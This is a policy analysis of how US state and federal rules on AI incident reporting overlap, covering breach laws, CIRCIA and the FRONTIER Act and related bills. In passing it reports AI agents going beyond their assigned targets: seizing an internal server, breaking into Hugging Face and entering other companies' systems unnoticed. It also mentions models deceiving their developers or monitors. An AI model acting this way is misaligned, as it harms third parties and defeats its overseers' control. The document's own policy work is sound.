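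Congress could set one form and deadline for AI incident reports and let each state decide which events developers must report. Developers would then have one form, though they might still have to apply several definitions of a reportable incident.

Bellia (2009), in *Federalization in Information Privacy Law*, replies that Schwartz exaggerates how much states have led on privacy and understates the case for a single federal standard. Schwartz worries that a broad federal law would become outdated because Congress would find it hard to amend. Bellia answers that narrow laws are hard to amend too, and that good design can help, for example by allowing lawsuits through which courts keep developing the law.

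The history of breach laws gives some support to both sides of the debate over a federal ceiling. States began requiring notice to regulators and closed the encryption loophole, which a federal ceiling in 2005 might have prevented. But states have also kept contradictory rules on the contents of notice letters for many years, and Greenwood and Vaaler suspect that inconsistent standards help explain why the laws have not worked better.

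### What carries over to AI incident reports

The breach laws show that states can reach broad agreement without Congress. Legislators copied California's law until every state had one, and companies with national customers could follow the strictest deadline everywhere. The frontier AI laws have converged faster, with three states adopting the same triggers in just over nine months. A developer that files everywhere within 72 hours is taking the same approach as those companies.

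However, state laws that agree can later diverge. New York's law originally covered only stolen data, but the state later added data that a hacker had merely seen. The frontier laws' shared triggers could diverge in the same way.

Florida's rule on low-risk breaches would also be useful for AI. A developer that decides an event doesn't meet a frontier law's reporting triggers files nothing, and the state never sees its reasons. If developers had to submit a short written explanation, as companies in Florida do, Cal OES could have read OpenAI's reasoning about the Hugging Face breach and asked about similar cases. The rule would need a clear threshold, such as any intrusion into another organization's systems, or developers would have to explain every minor malfunction.

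Other lessons from breach notice laws apply less well to frontier AI laws. Nearly every business holds personal data, and a state's breach law protects only its own residents, so each new state law covered more people. The frontier AI laws apply to a handful of companies, and their reporting triggers don't depend on where the victims live. If a fourth state passed the same law, companies would have to file another report, but it would probably reveal few new incidents.

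The effect of AI incident reports will also be much harder to measure than that of breach notices. Researchers had more than 265,000 identity theft complaints for 2009 alone and still disagree about whether breach laws work. Serious AI incidents are too rare for that kind of analysis, so officials will have to judge the frontier laws case by case, for example by checking whether a report led anyone to warn a victim or fix a safeguard.

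Breach notices and frontier incident reports differ most in secrecy. A breach notice goes to the people at risk, who can protect themselves, and it may publicly embarrass the company. Frontier incident reports go to officials and are exempt from public records laws. Kesari's result for regulators suggests that reporting to the government can help, but the companies he studied also had to tell consumers, so his figures do not show what a confidential report achieves alone.

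The frontier AI laws also impose no general duty to notify victims. Under California's breach law, a company that holds data for someone else must notify the owner of a breach. A comparable rule for AI would require a developer to warn any organization whose systems its agents had entered, as Anthropic tried to do voluntarily in July 2026.

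## Cyberattack reports: the federal plan to accept one report for several agencies

Breach laws developed state by state, but the overlap in cyberattack reporting is largely federal. Dozens of federal rules already require companies to report attacks to various agencies. In 2022 Congress added another requirement, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), but included a way to reduce duplicate reporting. Companies would report to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, unless they had already sent a similar report to another federal agency that shares it with CISA. No company has used this exception yet, because CISA has not issued the final rule that would put the reporting requirement into effect.

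### Who must report, and when

The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, requires a covered organization to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA may not demand incident reports sooner. The organization must also preserve relevant data and send updates until it tells CISA the incident is over. New York uses the same 72-hour deadline and reasonable-belief test for AI incidents but does not require updates.

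Congress left CISA to define who is covered. CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), would cover any organization in a critical infrastructure sector that is too large to count as a small business. Some organizations would be covered even if they are small businesses, such as hospitals with at least 100 beds and water systems serving more than 3,300 people. State and local governments with 50,000 or more residents would also have to report. CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organizations.

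A CIRCIA report would cover far more than the four items on a state AI form, including the vulnerabilities the attackers exploited, the defenses in place, the organization's response and who was probably responsible, as far as the organization knew.

In return, Congress exempted the reports from federal public records requests and barred agencies from using them as evidence in enforcement actions, according to Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. Under the U.S. Code, the protection also applies in state proceedings, but plaintiffs can still seek records that a company did not create solely for the report, such as its server logs. An organization that fails to report can be subpoenaed and, if it is a federal contractor, can lose government work.

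### The exception, step by step

Suppose a company has already reported an attack to another federal agency. Under the proposed rule, that report would replace the one to CISA only if it passed five tests:

1. **A legal duty.** A law, regulation or contract must have required the report to the other agency. A voluntary notice to NIST under the October 2026 AI guidance would not count.
2. **Similar contents.** CISA would generally ask whether the other agency's questions are "functionally equivalent" to its own.
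3. **Similar timing.** The other agency must receive the report early enough to pass it on by CISA's own deadline.
4. **An agreement.** CISA and the other agency must have an agreement and a working channel for sharing reports.
5. **Public notice.** CISA must have posted the agreement on its website. CISA could end an agreement at any time, and each company would have to confirm that the agreement covered its report.

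Identical deadlines may not be enough to pass the timing test. Defense contractors already have 72 hours to report a cyber incident to the Defense Department. Suppose a contractor discovers an attack at 9:00 on Monday and reports it to the department at 8:00 on Thursday, an hour before CISA's deadline. The statute normally gives a federal agency 24 hours to forward a report, so CISA might not receive it until Friday. The agreement would therefore have to guarantee that the agencies share reports almost instantly.

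Banks must notify their regulators within 36 hours, which leaves the regulators time to share the notice with CISA before CISA's own deadline. But the regulators ask for little more than an early warning, so a bank's notice would probably not contain enough to replace a report to CISA. CISA asks for so much information that few existing reports will cover all of it.

| Report a company already owes | Deadline | Could it replace the report to CISA? |
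|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, under a contract | 72 hours | Yes, with an agreement and near-instant sharing |
| Federal bank regulators | 36 hours | Probably not, because it contains too little |
| SEC | Four business days | No, because it arrives too late |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No, because New York is not a federal agency |

New York's financial cybersecurity rule sets the same reporting deadlines as CIRCIA, 72 hours for an incident and 24 hours for an extortion payment. But a report filed under New York's rule cannot replace a CIRCIA report, because the federal exception covers only reports to "another Federal agency." CISA could not change that by signing an agreement with New York.

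New York could solve the problem itself by accepting a copy of the federal report. Its regulators would then have to determine whether the federal limits on evidence allow them to use the copy against a bank. New York also could not count on CISA to send a copy, because the duty to share reports within 24 hours applies only between federal agencies.

The designation clauses in the state frontier laws need no agreement between governments. In New York, the developer sends the copy of its report. CIRCIA instead requires the agencies to share reports with each other, which is easier for companies but can't start until the agencies have signed an agreement and built the channel to do so.

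### The 2023 count and the proposals

CIRCIA also created a Cyber Incident Reporting Council, led by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), to reconcile federal reporting rules. In September 2023 DHS published the council's findings. The council found 45 requirements at 22 agencies, with seven more on the way, according to IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex, federal report finds* (2023).

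DHS made eight recommendations, mainly that agencies adopt a model definition of a reportable incident, common deadlines and triggers, and a model form. SecurityWeek's *DHS Publishes New Recommendations on Cyber Incident Reporting* adds that DHS described when a company might delay a report, for example to protect a police investigation.

Almost three years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made its own count. Its *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) found 48 regulations from 27 agencies that require private companies to report cyber incidents, 15 of them in financial services. GAO used its own method, so the rise from 45 to 48 may not be real, but the new count suggests that the overlap has not shrunk. As of May 2026, DHS had not reported what it had done about its eight recommendations.

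### A rule that keeps missing its dates

CISA published the proposed rule in April 2024, which gave it until October 2025 to finish. It missed that deadline and then a target of May 2026. A lapse in government funding forced it to cancel public meetings that spring, and it held them in June instead. CISA also missed a September target, then sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1. The review was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

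There appears to be no public count of signed agreements. Any that exist could not yet excuse a company from a reporting duty, because both the duty to report to CISA and the agencies' duty to share reports begin with the final rule. In 2025, members of the House were still pressing CISA to brief them on harmonization, and Mondaq's *Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* suggested that this pressure might lead the agency to pursue agreements.

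Since November 9, 2026, CISA's voluntary reporting form has asked in more detail what kind of attack occurred, using a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods. The agency did not say whether it would use the new form under CIRCIA.

### What companies object to, and what officials reply

Companies complain most about having to report one attack several times while still responding to it. At a GAO panel in July 2026, participants from financial services gave the example of three reports that each define an incident differently: a credit union's report due within 72 hours, a CIRCIA report due within 24 to 72 hours and an SEC disclosure due within four business days. Participants in GAO's earlier panels said such reporting took time away from responding to attacks.

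The panels are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a post by a consultant to energy companies, notes that the July panel had six members, all chosen by GAO from organizations that had already filed public comments on the subject. When GAO wrote "a few," it meant one or two people. But the complaint matches GAO's own reading of the regulations, so there is little reason to doubt that the overlap exists.

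CISA replies that the statute leaves every other agency's powers intact, so it cannot excuse a company from reporting to the SEC or a bank regulator. It can only choose not to require a second report itself. CISA has said it will work with other agencies to reduce duplication, and it intends to explore a single report for financial companies. It also points out that the rules serve different purposes, so their deadlines and recipients differ.

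Commenters also wanted CISA to cover fewer organizations and impose less paperwork. In September 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Companies cannot check this yet because the text is not public. The law firm Wiley, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), could not tell how far CISA had changed its proposal.

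### Why one government has found this hard

The agencies all belong to the federal government, and Congress told them to coordinate, so their task was much easier than it would be for the federal government and three states. They have still made little progress, partly because of how Congress designed the law. It told the council to harmonize the rules but gave it no new regulatory power, so each agency can keep its own definition and CISA has to negotiate with the others one at a time.

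Turnover and delay have also held back the plan. In 2025 the administration paused a broader harmonization effort while it reviewed its predecessor's policy, and a separate forum of regulators has been inactive since late 2024. Meanwhile, agencies keep writing new rules. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line*, reports that another 72-hour reporting duty for contractors is close to completion.

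Common forms are easier to achieve than common definitions. Electric utilities can already use an Energy Department form for the reports that their industry's reliability standards require. Ampyx Cyber calls this a small working example of one form serving two sets of rules. But the two sets of rules still have different reporting thresholds, so a utility must check each one separately, even when it uses the same form for both.

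That limits the savings. CISA estimated that its rule would cost industry $1.4 billion over 11 years. The largest part was learning what the rule requires, followed by preserving data and then filing the reports. For AI developers, keeping the definition the same across the three states is probably worth more than any later agreement to accept each other's reports.

### When an AI company would owe a report

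The proposed CIRCIA rule would very probably cover a large AI developer. It includes any company that knowingly supplies software or information technology services to the federal government, and most large technology companies would exceed the small-business limit anyway. It is less clear which incidents the developer would have to report, because CIRCIA places the duty on the organization that *experiences* an incident, while the state frontier laws place it on the company that built the model.

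If a thief steals the weights of a developer's valuable model, the developer is the victim, and the theft would probably be a substantial loss of confidentiality. The developer would have to report the theft to CISA within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt, whereas the state frontier laws would not require a report in that case.

If a developer's model broke into another company, that company would have to file the report, provided the rule covered the company. After the July 2026 breach, Hugging Face would have reported an attack by an unknown party and then updated the report once OpenAI came forward. As with breach notices, the companies that Claude entered unnoticed would not have had to report until Anthropic contacted them. OpenAI and Anthropic would not have had to report the harm to others, although they could have done so voluntarily with the same legal protections.

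**The model compromises the developer's own systems.** If the rule had been in force when OpenAI found its agents in control of an internal server on July 5, the company might have owed CISA a report by July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI could have argued that the loss was not substantial. It might also have cited the exclusion for good-faith hacking that a system's owner has specifically requested, such as a hired security tester's work. The second argument seems weak, because OpenAI had asked its agents to attack test targets, and the server was not one of them.

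CIRCIA could therefore lead to reports of some AI incidents that the state laws miss, including thefts and early losses of control. Those reports would go to CISA, which must share them with the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours but has no matching deadline for telling Cal OES or the offices in New York and Illinois.

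## The bills in Congress: replacing the state reports or adding a federal one

Congress wrote CIRCIA to address hacking, so it would cover AI incidents only incidentally. Members of Congress have since proposed incident reports designed for frontier AI, and they have argued most about what should happen to the state reports. In 2025 the leading proposal would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them. In mid-2026 two House texts paired a federal incident report with preemption of state laws. The three main bills of December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place.

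### A ten-year pause with no federal report

The 2025 budget package included a moratorium on state AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but would have spared laws that make AI easier to adopt. It would not have replaced the blocked laws with any federal duty.

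Senate rules keep provisions that have little to do with the budget out of budget bills. To get around this, the Senate Commerce Committee tied the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* described in June 2025. A state could have kept its AI laws by giving up the money. Negotiators later cut the moratorium to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

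At that point no state had a frontier AI law. California's SB 53 was still a bill, and New York's legislature had only just passed the RAISE Act. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that these two bills and a third in Michigan overlapped in several important ways, so the states were converging on an approach before Congress had one. If the moratorium had survived, California could not have enforced its reporting duty, and OpenAI would have faced pressure to explain the Hugging Face breach only from general law and publicity.

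The executive order of December 2025 revived the campaign against state AI laws, but only Congress could write a federal duty to replace them.

### The June draft: a federal report in 15 days

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that combined replacing the state reports with adding a federal one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have required developers to report a critical safety incident to the director of CAISI within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have required them to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

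The draft borrowed the name "critical safety incident" from the states but listed only three triggers:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft;
- a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures;
- loss of control of a model.

None of these requires an injury, so the theft of a model would have been reportable at once. But the threshold for reporting failed safeguards was very low. A user who gets a chatbot to bypass its filters has arguably caused a failure of risk mitigation, and large developers see this constantly. Read literally, the draft would have required developers to send CAISI the many minor notices that Cal OES says it wants to avoid.

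In return, states could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." This preemption would have lasted three years. The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, and expressly protected state laws on what happens afterwards.

That line would have split the state reporting laws in an odd way. If agents using a released model broke into a hospital, California could probably still have required a report. But OpenAI's research prototype was never meant for release, so requiring a report on its role in the Hugging Face breach might have counted as regulating development. In that case, the states would have lost reports on the models that Arnold and Llerena expect to be the most capable and the least guarded.

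Readers disagreed about how much state law the draft would override. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override state laws such as the one Illinois had just passed. The Future of Privacy Forum expected it to affect the three frontier laws most. The Forum's reading fits the text better, since those laws also require safety frameworks that cover decisions made before release.

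Most of the criticism of the draft concerned preemption. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the *Examiner* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its focus on catastrophic risk but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed but judged it net-negative as written because its preemption was so broad.

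### The July bill: 72 hours and the states' own triggers

Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23, seven weeks after the draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) returned to the four state triggers and the New York deadline. The deadline changed from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

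The sponsors' one large change to the state triggers was to drop the injury condition for theft and loss of control, so three of the four triggers require no harm.

| | State frontier laws | June draft | July bill (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers of any size | Frontier developers with over $50 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers of any size |
| Theft of a model's weights | Only after a death or injury | Always | Always |
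| Loss of control | Only after a death or injury | Always | Always |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Deception of the developer | If it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Not listed | Same as the states |
| Failure of safeguards | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
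| Recipient | State offices | Director of CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| State access | Direct | Attorneys general who opt in | Attorneys general who opt in |
| State laws blocked | | Those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Those that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about risk transparency, audits or incident reports |
| How long the block lasts | | Three years | No end date |

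One early warning at OpenAI came on July 5, 2026, when responders found that the agents had taken over an internal server. If that was a loss of control, the June draft would have required a report by July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The July bill would have required it by July 8, three days before the attack began. Neither text defines loss of control, so OpenAI could have disputed that it had to report at all.

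The July bill would also give the recipient more power to act on a report. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra outside assessment of a *very large* developer, one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. This would partly address LaRoche's objection that the state laws require a report but no investigation. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which no state office can do.

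The fines are much higher than the states'. A developer could be fined up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so one that filed ten days late could owe $10 million. Smaller developers could be fined too, whereas the state laws penalize only large ones.

The bill expressly exempts the outside assessments from federal public records requests but has no such exemption for incident reports, which might make companies less candid. It requires the Under Secretary to let only officials who need to know see the reports, and existing exemptions for trade secrets would protect some of their contents, but CIRCIA gives companies much firmer protection.

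### What "new substantive obligations" would block

The July bill's preemption clause would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill after the sponsors narrowed the clause, according to Capitol Releases.

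The word "new" could cause years of litigation, because a court could read it in two ways.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, writes that the bill would take precedence over new state laws. If "new" means passed after the bill, the laws of California, New York and Illinois would stay in force. A developer whose stolen model had injured a hospital patient would then file with Commerce as well as with those three states. The states would also lose the power to improve their laws, because an added requirement, such as New York's DIGIT asking for a follow-up report on causes, would be a new obligation.

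A court might instead ask whether a state requires something that federal law does not. California's law has narrower triggers and a longer deadline than the July bill, so it would add little except a second recipient. Lawyers could argue either side of whether sending the same facts to a second office is a substantive obligation.

The bill summary described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) suggests that the sponsors wanted a uniform national standard, but it is unclear whether the bill would create one under either reading.

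The bill would also block more state reporting rules than its federal duty replaces. It requires reports only about frontier models, but it bars states from requiring developers to report safety or security incidents involving any AI model. A state could not adopt Matias and Zhang's proposal to cover smaller models, at least for the companies that build them, but it could still require reports from a hospital or bank that only uses an agent. The ban also covers reports of a "material failure of a safety mitigation," a version of the June trigger that the sponsors dropped from the federal duty, so neither level of government would require a report of such a failure.

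The bill could also leave a gap before federal reporting begins, because it gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set up the reporting channel but does not delay preemption. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, preemption would begin that day, and the federal channel might not open until August 28. During those months, a developer that discovered a theft of its weights might have no office to notify unless someone was in imminent danger. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, asked Congress not to preempt state laws until the federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases.

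### The December bills: a floor

H.R. 9925 is still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 other AI bills by mid-September, but that none had reached the floor.

In November, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. It turned the ceiling into a floor, and it added a category of catastrophic risk for AI systems that improve themselves, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Two more proposals followed within weeks. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would preempt stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how closely the government would watch developers, as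 Hashim and colleagues explain:

- **The revised FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent verification organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, also uses independent verifiers but would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three.

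The SAFE AI Act could change what officials learn about incidents even if the reporting rules stayed the same. An evaluator working inside OpenAI in June 2026 might have seen the monitoring alert before the company decided whether it was reportable. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would help victims such as Hugging Face but give developers another reason to write cautious reports.

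Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment. If it became law in July 2027, its main provisions would start in January 2029. Until then, the state reports would probably remain the only mandatory ones designed for frontier AI.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down, to report incidents and to preserve forensic records, according to Lieu's office. The state frontier laws do not require developers to preserve such records.

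### Whether a federal report would satisfy the states

California, New York and Illinois each let a state office accept a federal standard in place of the state report. These designation clauses would have little effect under a federal ceiling, because the state duty would be gone. They would matter if a court read "new" as leaving the state laws in force, and they would matter most under a federal floor, where nothing else would keep a developer from having to report twice.

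**The June draft** would have come close to California's standard and may have met it. Its deadline matched the state's, and it was stricter on theft and loss of control. But it did not list deception, so Cal OES would have had to decide whether a model that deceives its monitors has caused a "failure" of risk mitigation. It probably has, if monitoring is one of the safeguards. The draft would not have met New York's standard, because its 15-day deadline was far longer than the state's 72 hours.

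The July bill would easily meet both states' standards. It covers all four state triggers, drops two of the conditions attached to them, and has the same deadline as New York, starting from the same point. Its definition of catastrophic risk is close to the states', though it excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The bill's computing threshold might not keep matching California's, because the Under Secretary could raise it by regulation but could not lower it. If it rose, a model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations would remain covered in California but drop out of the federal duty. Cal OES would have to check every change and might have to revoke its designation.

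New York also demands a copy of each federal report at the same time as federal officials receive it. The July bill could preempt that demand as a reporting duty. The bill would instead let state attorneys general opt in to receive the federal reports and sue to enforce the federal duty. But in New York the copies would go to Attorney General Letitia James rather than DIGIT, and in California they would go to the Attorney General rather than Cal OES, which is trained to respond to emergencies.

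State access would also depend on federal rules, because the attorneys general would opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, the states could end up with neither their own reports nor copies of the federal ones.

Illinois has the condition that is hardest to meet, because it accepts only a federal standard that includes independent audits of incident reporting. The June draft came closer to meeting it, because its licensed auditors would have checked compliance with the reporting section. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a yearly audit of large developers under the July bill, but that audit tests whether a company follows its own safety framework.

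The December bills could work with the state clauses as written. If Congress enacted a floor with the July bill's triggers and deadline, Cal OES and DIGIT could designate it, and a developer could send one report to Commerce and a copy to New York. California's clause requires no copy, so to receive the reports, Cal OES would need either a change in California law or a promise from Commerce to share them.

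### If a court struck the federal duty and kept the ban

If a bill limits state powers in exchange for a federal duty, a court could strike down one part and leave the other in force. Suppose Congress enacted the July bill and an AI company sued, arguing that compulsory reports violate the First Amendment, as the executive order suggested some state disclosure laws might. If the company won, the judge would have to decide whether the rest of the act survived without the reporting section, a question called *severability*. Congress often answers it in advance with a clause, but the July bill has none, so judges would ask whether Congress would have wanted the remainder on its own.

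If the preemption clause survived, no government could require developers to report an AI safety incident as such. What remained would be the law that applied to the 2026 incidents apart from SB 53, along with any CIRCIA rule then in force:

- state suits under general law, such as California's unfair competition and nuisance claims against OpenAI;
- breach notices when personal data leaks;
- state rules for the businesses that use AI;
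- voluntary reports under the October 2026 guidance.

That is close to what the 2025 moratorium would have done, though in a narrower area. If a developer found a stolen copy of its weights before anyone had been hurt, no reporting law would require it to tell the public.

A court might not let the July bill's ban on state incident reports stand without the federal reporting duty. The two are part of one bargain, and a judge could find that Congress would not have passed one without the other. The ban might also be unconstitutional on its own. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a sports betting case, the Supreme Court held that Congress may not simply order states not to pass laws, and that a valid preemption clause has to regulate private parties. Without the federal duty, the ban would look more like an order to the states. Developers would answer that it gives them a right to be free of state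 reporting rules, and the Court has upheld a similar clause that protects airlines from state regulation.

If a court struck down the federal report but kept the ban on state rules, the June draft would have limited the resulting gap in reporting to three years. However, the draft's findings gave a judge some reason to keep the ban, because they described preempting state rules as a purpose of the section and tied that purpose only loosely to federal oversight. The December bills largely avoid this problem, because California's report would remain in place if a court struck down the federal one.

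Congress could solve most of this problem by providing that preemption begins only when the federal channel opens and ends whenever the federal duty stops, whether because of a court ruling, an expired authorization or an unstaffed office. Such a clause would place no extra burden on developers as long as the federal system worked.

### The case for one national rule

The argument for a ceiling rests on three premises, and each is stronger for AI regulation in general than for incident reports.

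A company can send the same incident report to three offices with little extra work, so the case against duplicate state rules is weaker for reporting than for training. In a draft statute, the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that a patchwork of state rules on how developers design, train and release models burdens commerce and harms startups and open-source projects in particular. This is plausible for training rules, because a company cannot easily train one model three ways. The burden of reporting on startups is also slight, since few of them train models above 10^26 operations. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the July bill's Republican sponsors, praised it for covering only a handful of companies, which weakens the claim that small firms need protection from the state versions.

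State definitions have not diverged so far, because New York and Illinois copied California's triggers word for word. It is reasonable to expect that they will. In November 2026 California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors at AI labs, and OpenAI has asked the state to widen its definition of an incident. But Congress cannot be relied on for stable definitions either. Obernolte and Trahan changed theirs substantially in seven weeks, and the October guidance already uses a different one. The overlapping federal rules on cyber incidents show that a single government can also produce many definitions.

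The strongest of the three premises is that Washington has the expertise. Federal evaluators test frontier models and the NSA tracks the hackers who might steal them, while New York's DIGIT has barely begun to hire. OpenAI has proposed "reverse federalism," in which Congress would write the state laws into federal law and then preempt them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) replies that federal evaluation would bind companies only as far as CAISI's capacity allows, so the center would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for three years, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

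Even if all three premises hold, they support a single federal definition and a federal office that receives every report, but not a ban on states receiving the reports too. To justify a ban, a developer would have to show that sending a copy to the state does harm, perhaps because more readers mean more leaks and lawsuits. Confidentiality rules would address that worry more directly than preemption.

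### The case for a floor

Supporters of state authority often start by citing the federal government's record on AI legislation. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) objected that the June draft left oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections. States acted first, and the Future of Privacy Forum shows that the June draft closely followed their laws.

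The states acted first, but that does not make their laws better. Both House texts had broader triggers for theft and loss of control than any state law, and either might have required a report on Hugging Face. For learning of that breach alone, the July bill was a better choice than SB 53. The stronger argument for keeping state laws is that they make it easier to correct mistakes later. If federal law were a ceiling, only Congress could add a new trigger, such as one for near-misses, and Congress amends its laws slowly. If it were a floor, one state could try the trigger and others could copy it, which is how states closed the encryption loophole in their breach laws.

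A second argument is that federal offices can lose their money, staff or independence. The June draft would have ended CAISI's legal authorization after three years, and a lapse in funding has helped delay CISA's CIRCIA rule. State offices are vulnerable too, and they are smaller. But four offices are less likely to all fail at once than a single office is to fail, and keeping them costs little if they all read the same text.

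The July bill partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general who have opted in enforce the federal duty when the federal government does not. But if the US Attorney General files suit, a state's case over the same violations stops while the federal one is pending, even if the state's case is stronger.

The Cruise case showed that a second authority needs more than a copy of the same incomplete report. A second authority helps when it can talk to the first, demand more information or act on its own powers. An attorney general with a copy of a federal AI report could do some of this under general state law. Cal OES has no express power to ask a developer for more information, so it could do little with a copy except warn people.

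However, duplicate reports can confuse investigators, as NHTSA found with crashes. That is a reason to accept a single shared report with a reference number, which a federal floor allows as easily as a ceiling. For incident reports, the evidence seems to favor a floor. Overlapping rules cause problems mainly because their definitions differ, and a good federal definition could become the common one through the designation clauses without taking away any state's power.

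### What the new Congress changes

These bills will expire when the new Congress convenes in early January 2027 unless they become law first. According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), some Democrats feared in October that Republicans would use the rest of the session to pass a bill of their own choosing. Two candidates were the July FRONTIER Act and a reported bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, which seemed far from a deal. As of December 4, Trahan was still discussing her revision with Obernolte.

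Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill that preempts state frontier AI laws and gives little in return now looks very unlikely to pass. A bill that sets a federal minimum standard would still need support from at least four Republican senators, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump would also have to sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. His administration has spent a year attacking state AI laws.

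Those numbers could bring preemption back into negotiations. Republicans might offer their votes in exchange for a narrower or temporary ceiling, much like the one Trahan accepted in July. Democrats may not agree on how to respond. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) expects the party to fracture because the Democrats who won in November are very different from one another and have little consensus on AI.

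The majority's committee chairs can subpoena companies without the president's approval or 60 votes in the Senate, and many of the incoming chairs have promised to investigate the AI industry. A subpoena could bring out the details of OpenAI's losses of control that California's Attorney General says he could not get. But it would cover only incidents that a committee already suspected, and a reporting duty is mainly meant to reveal the others.
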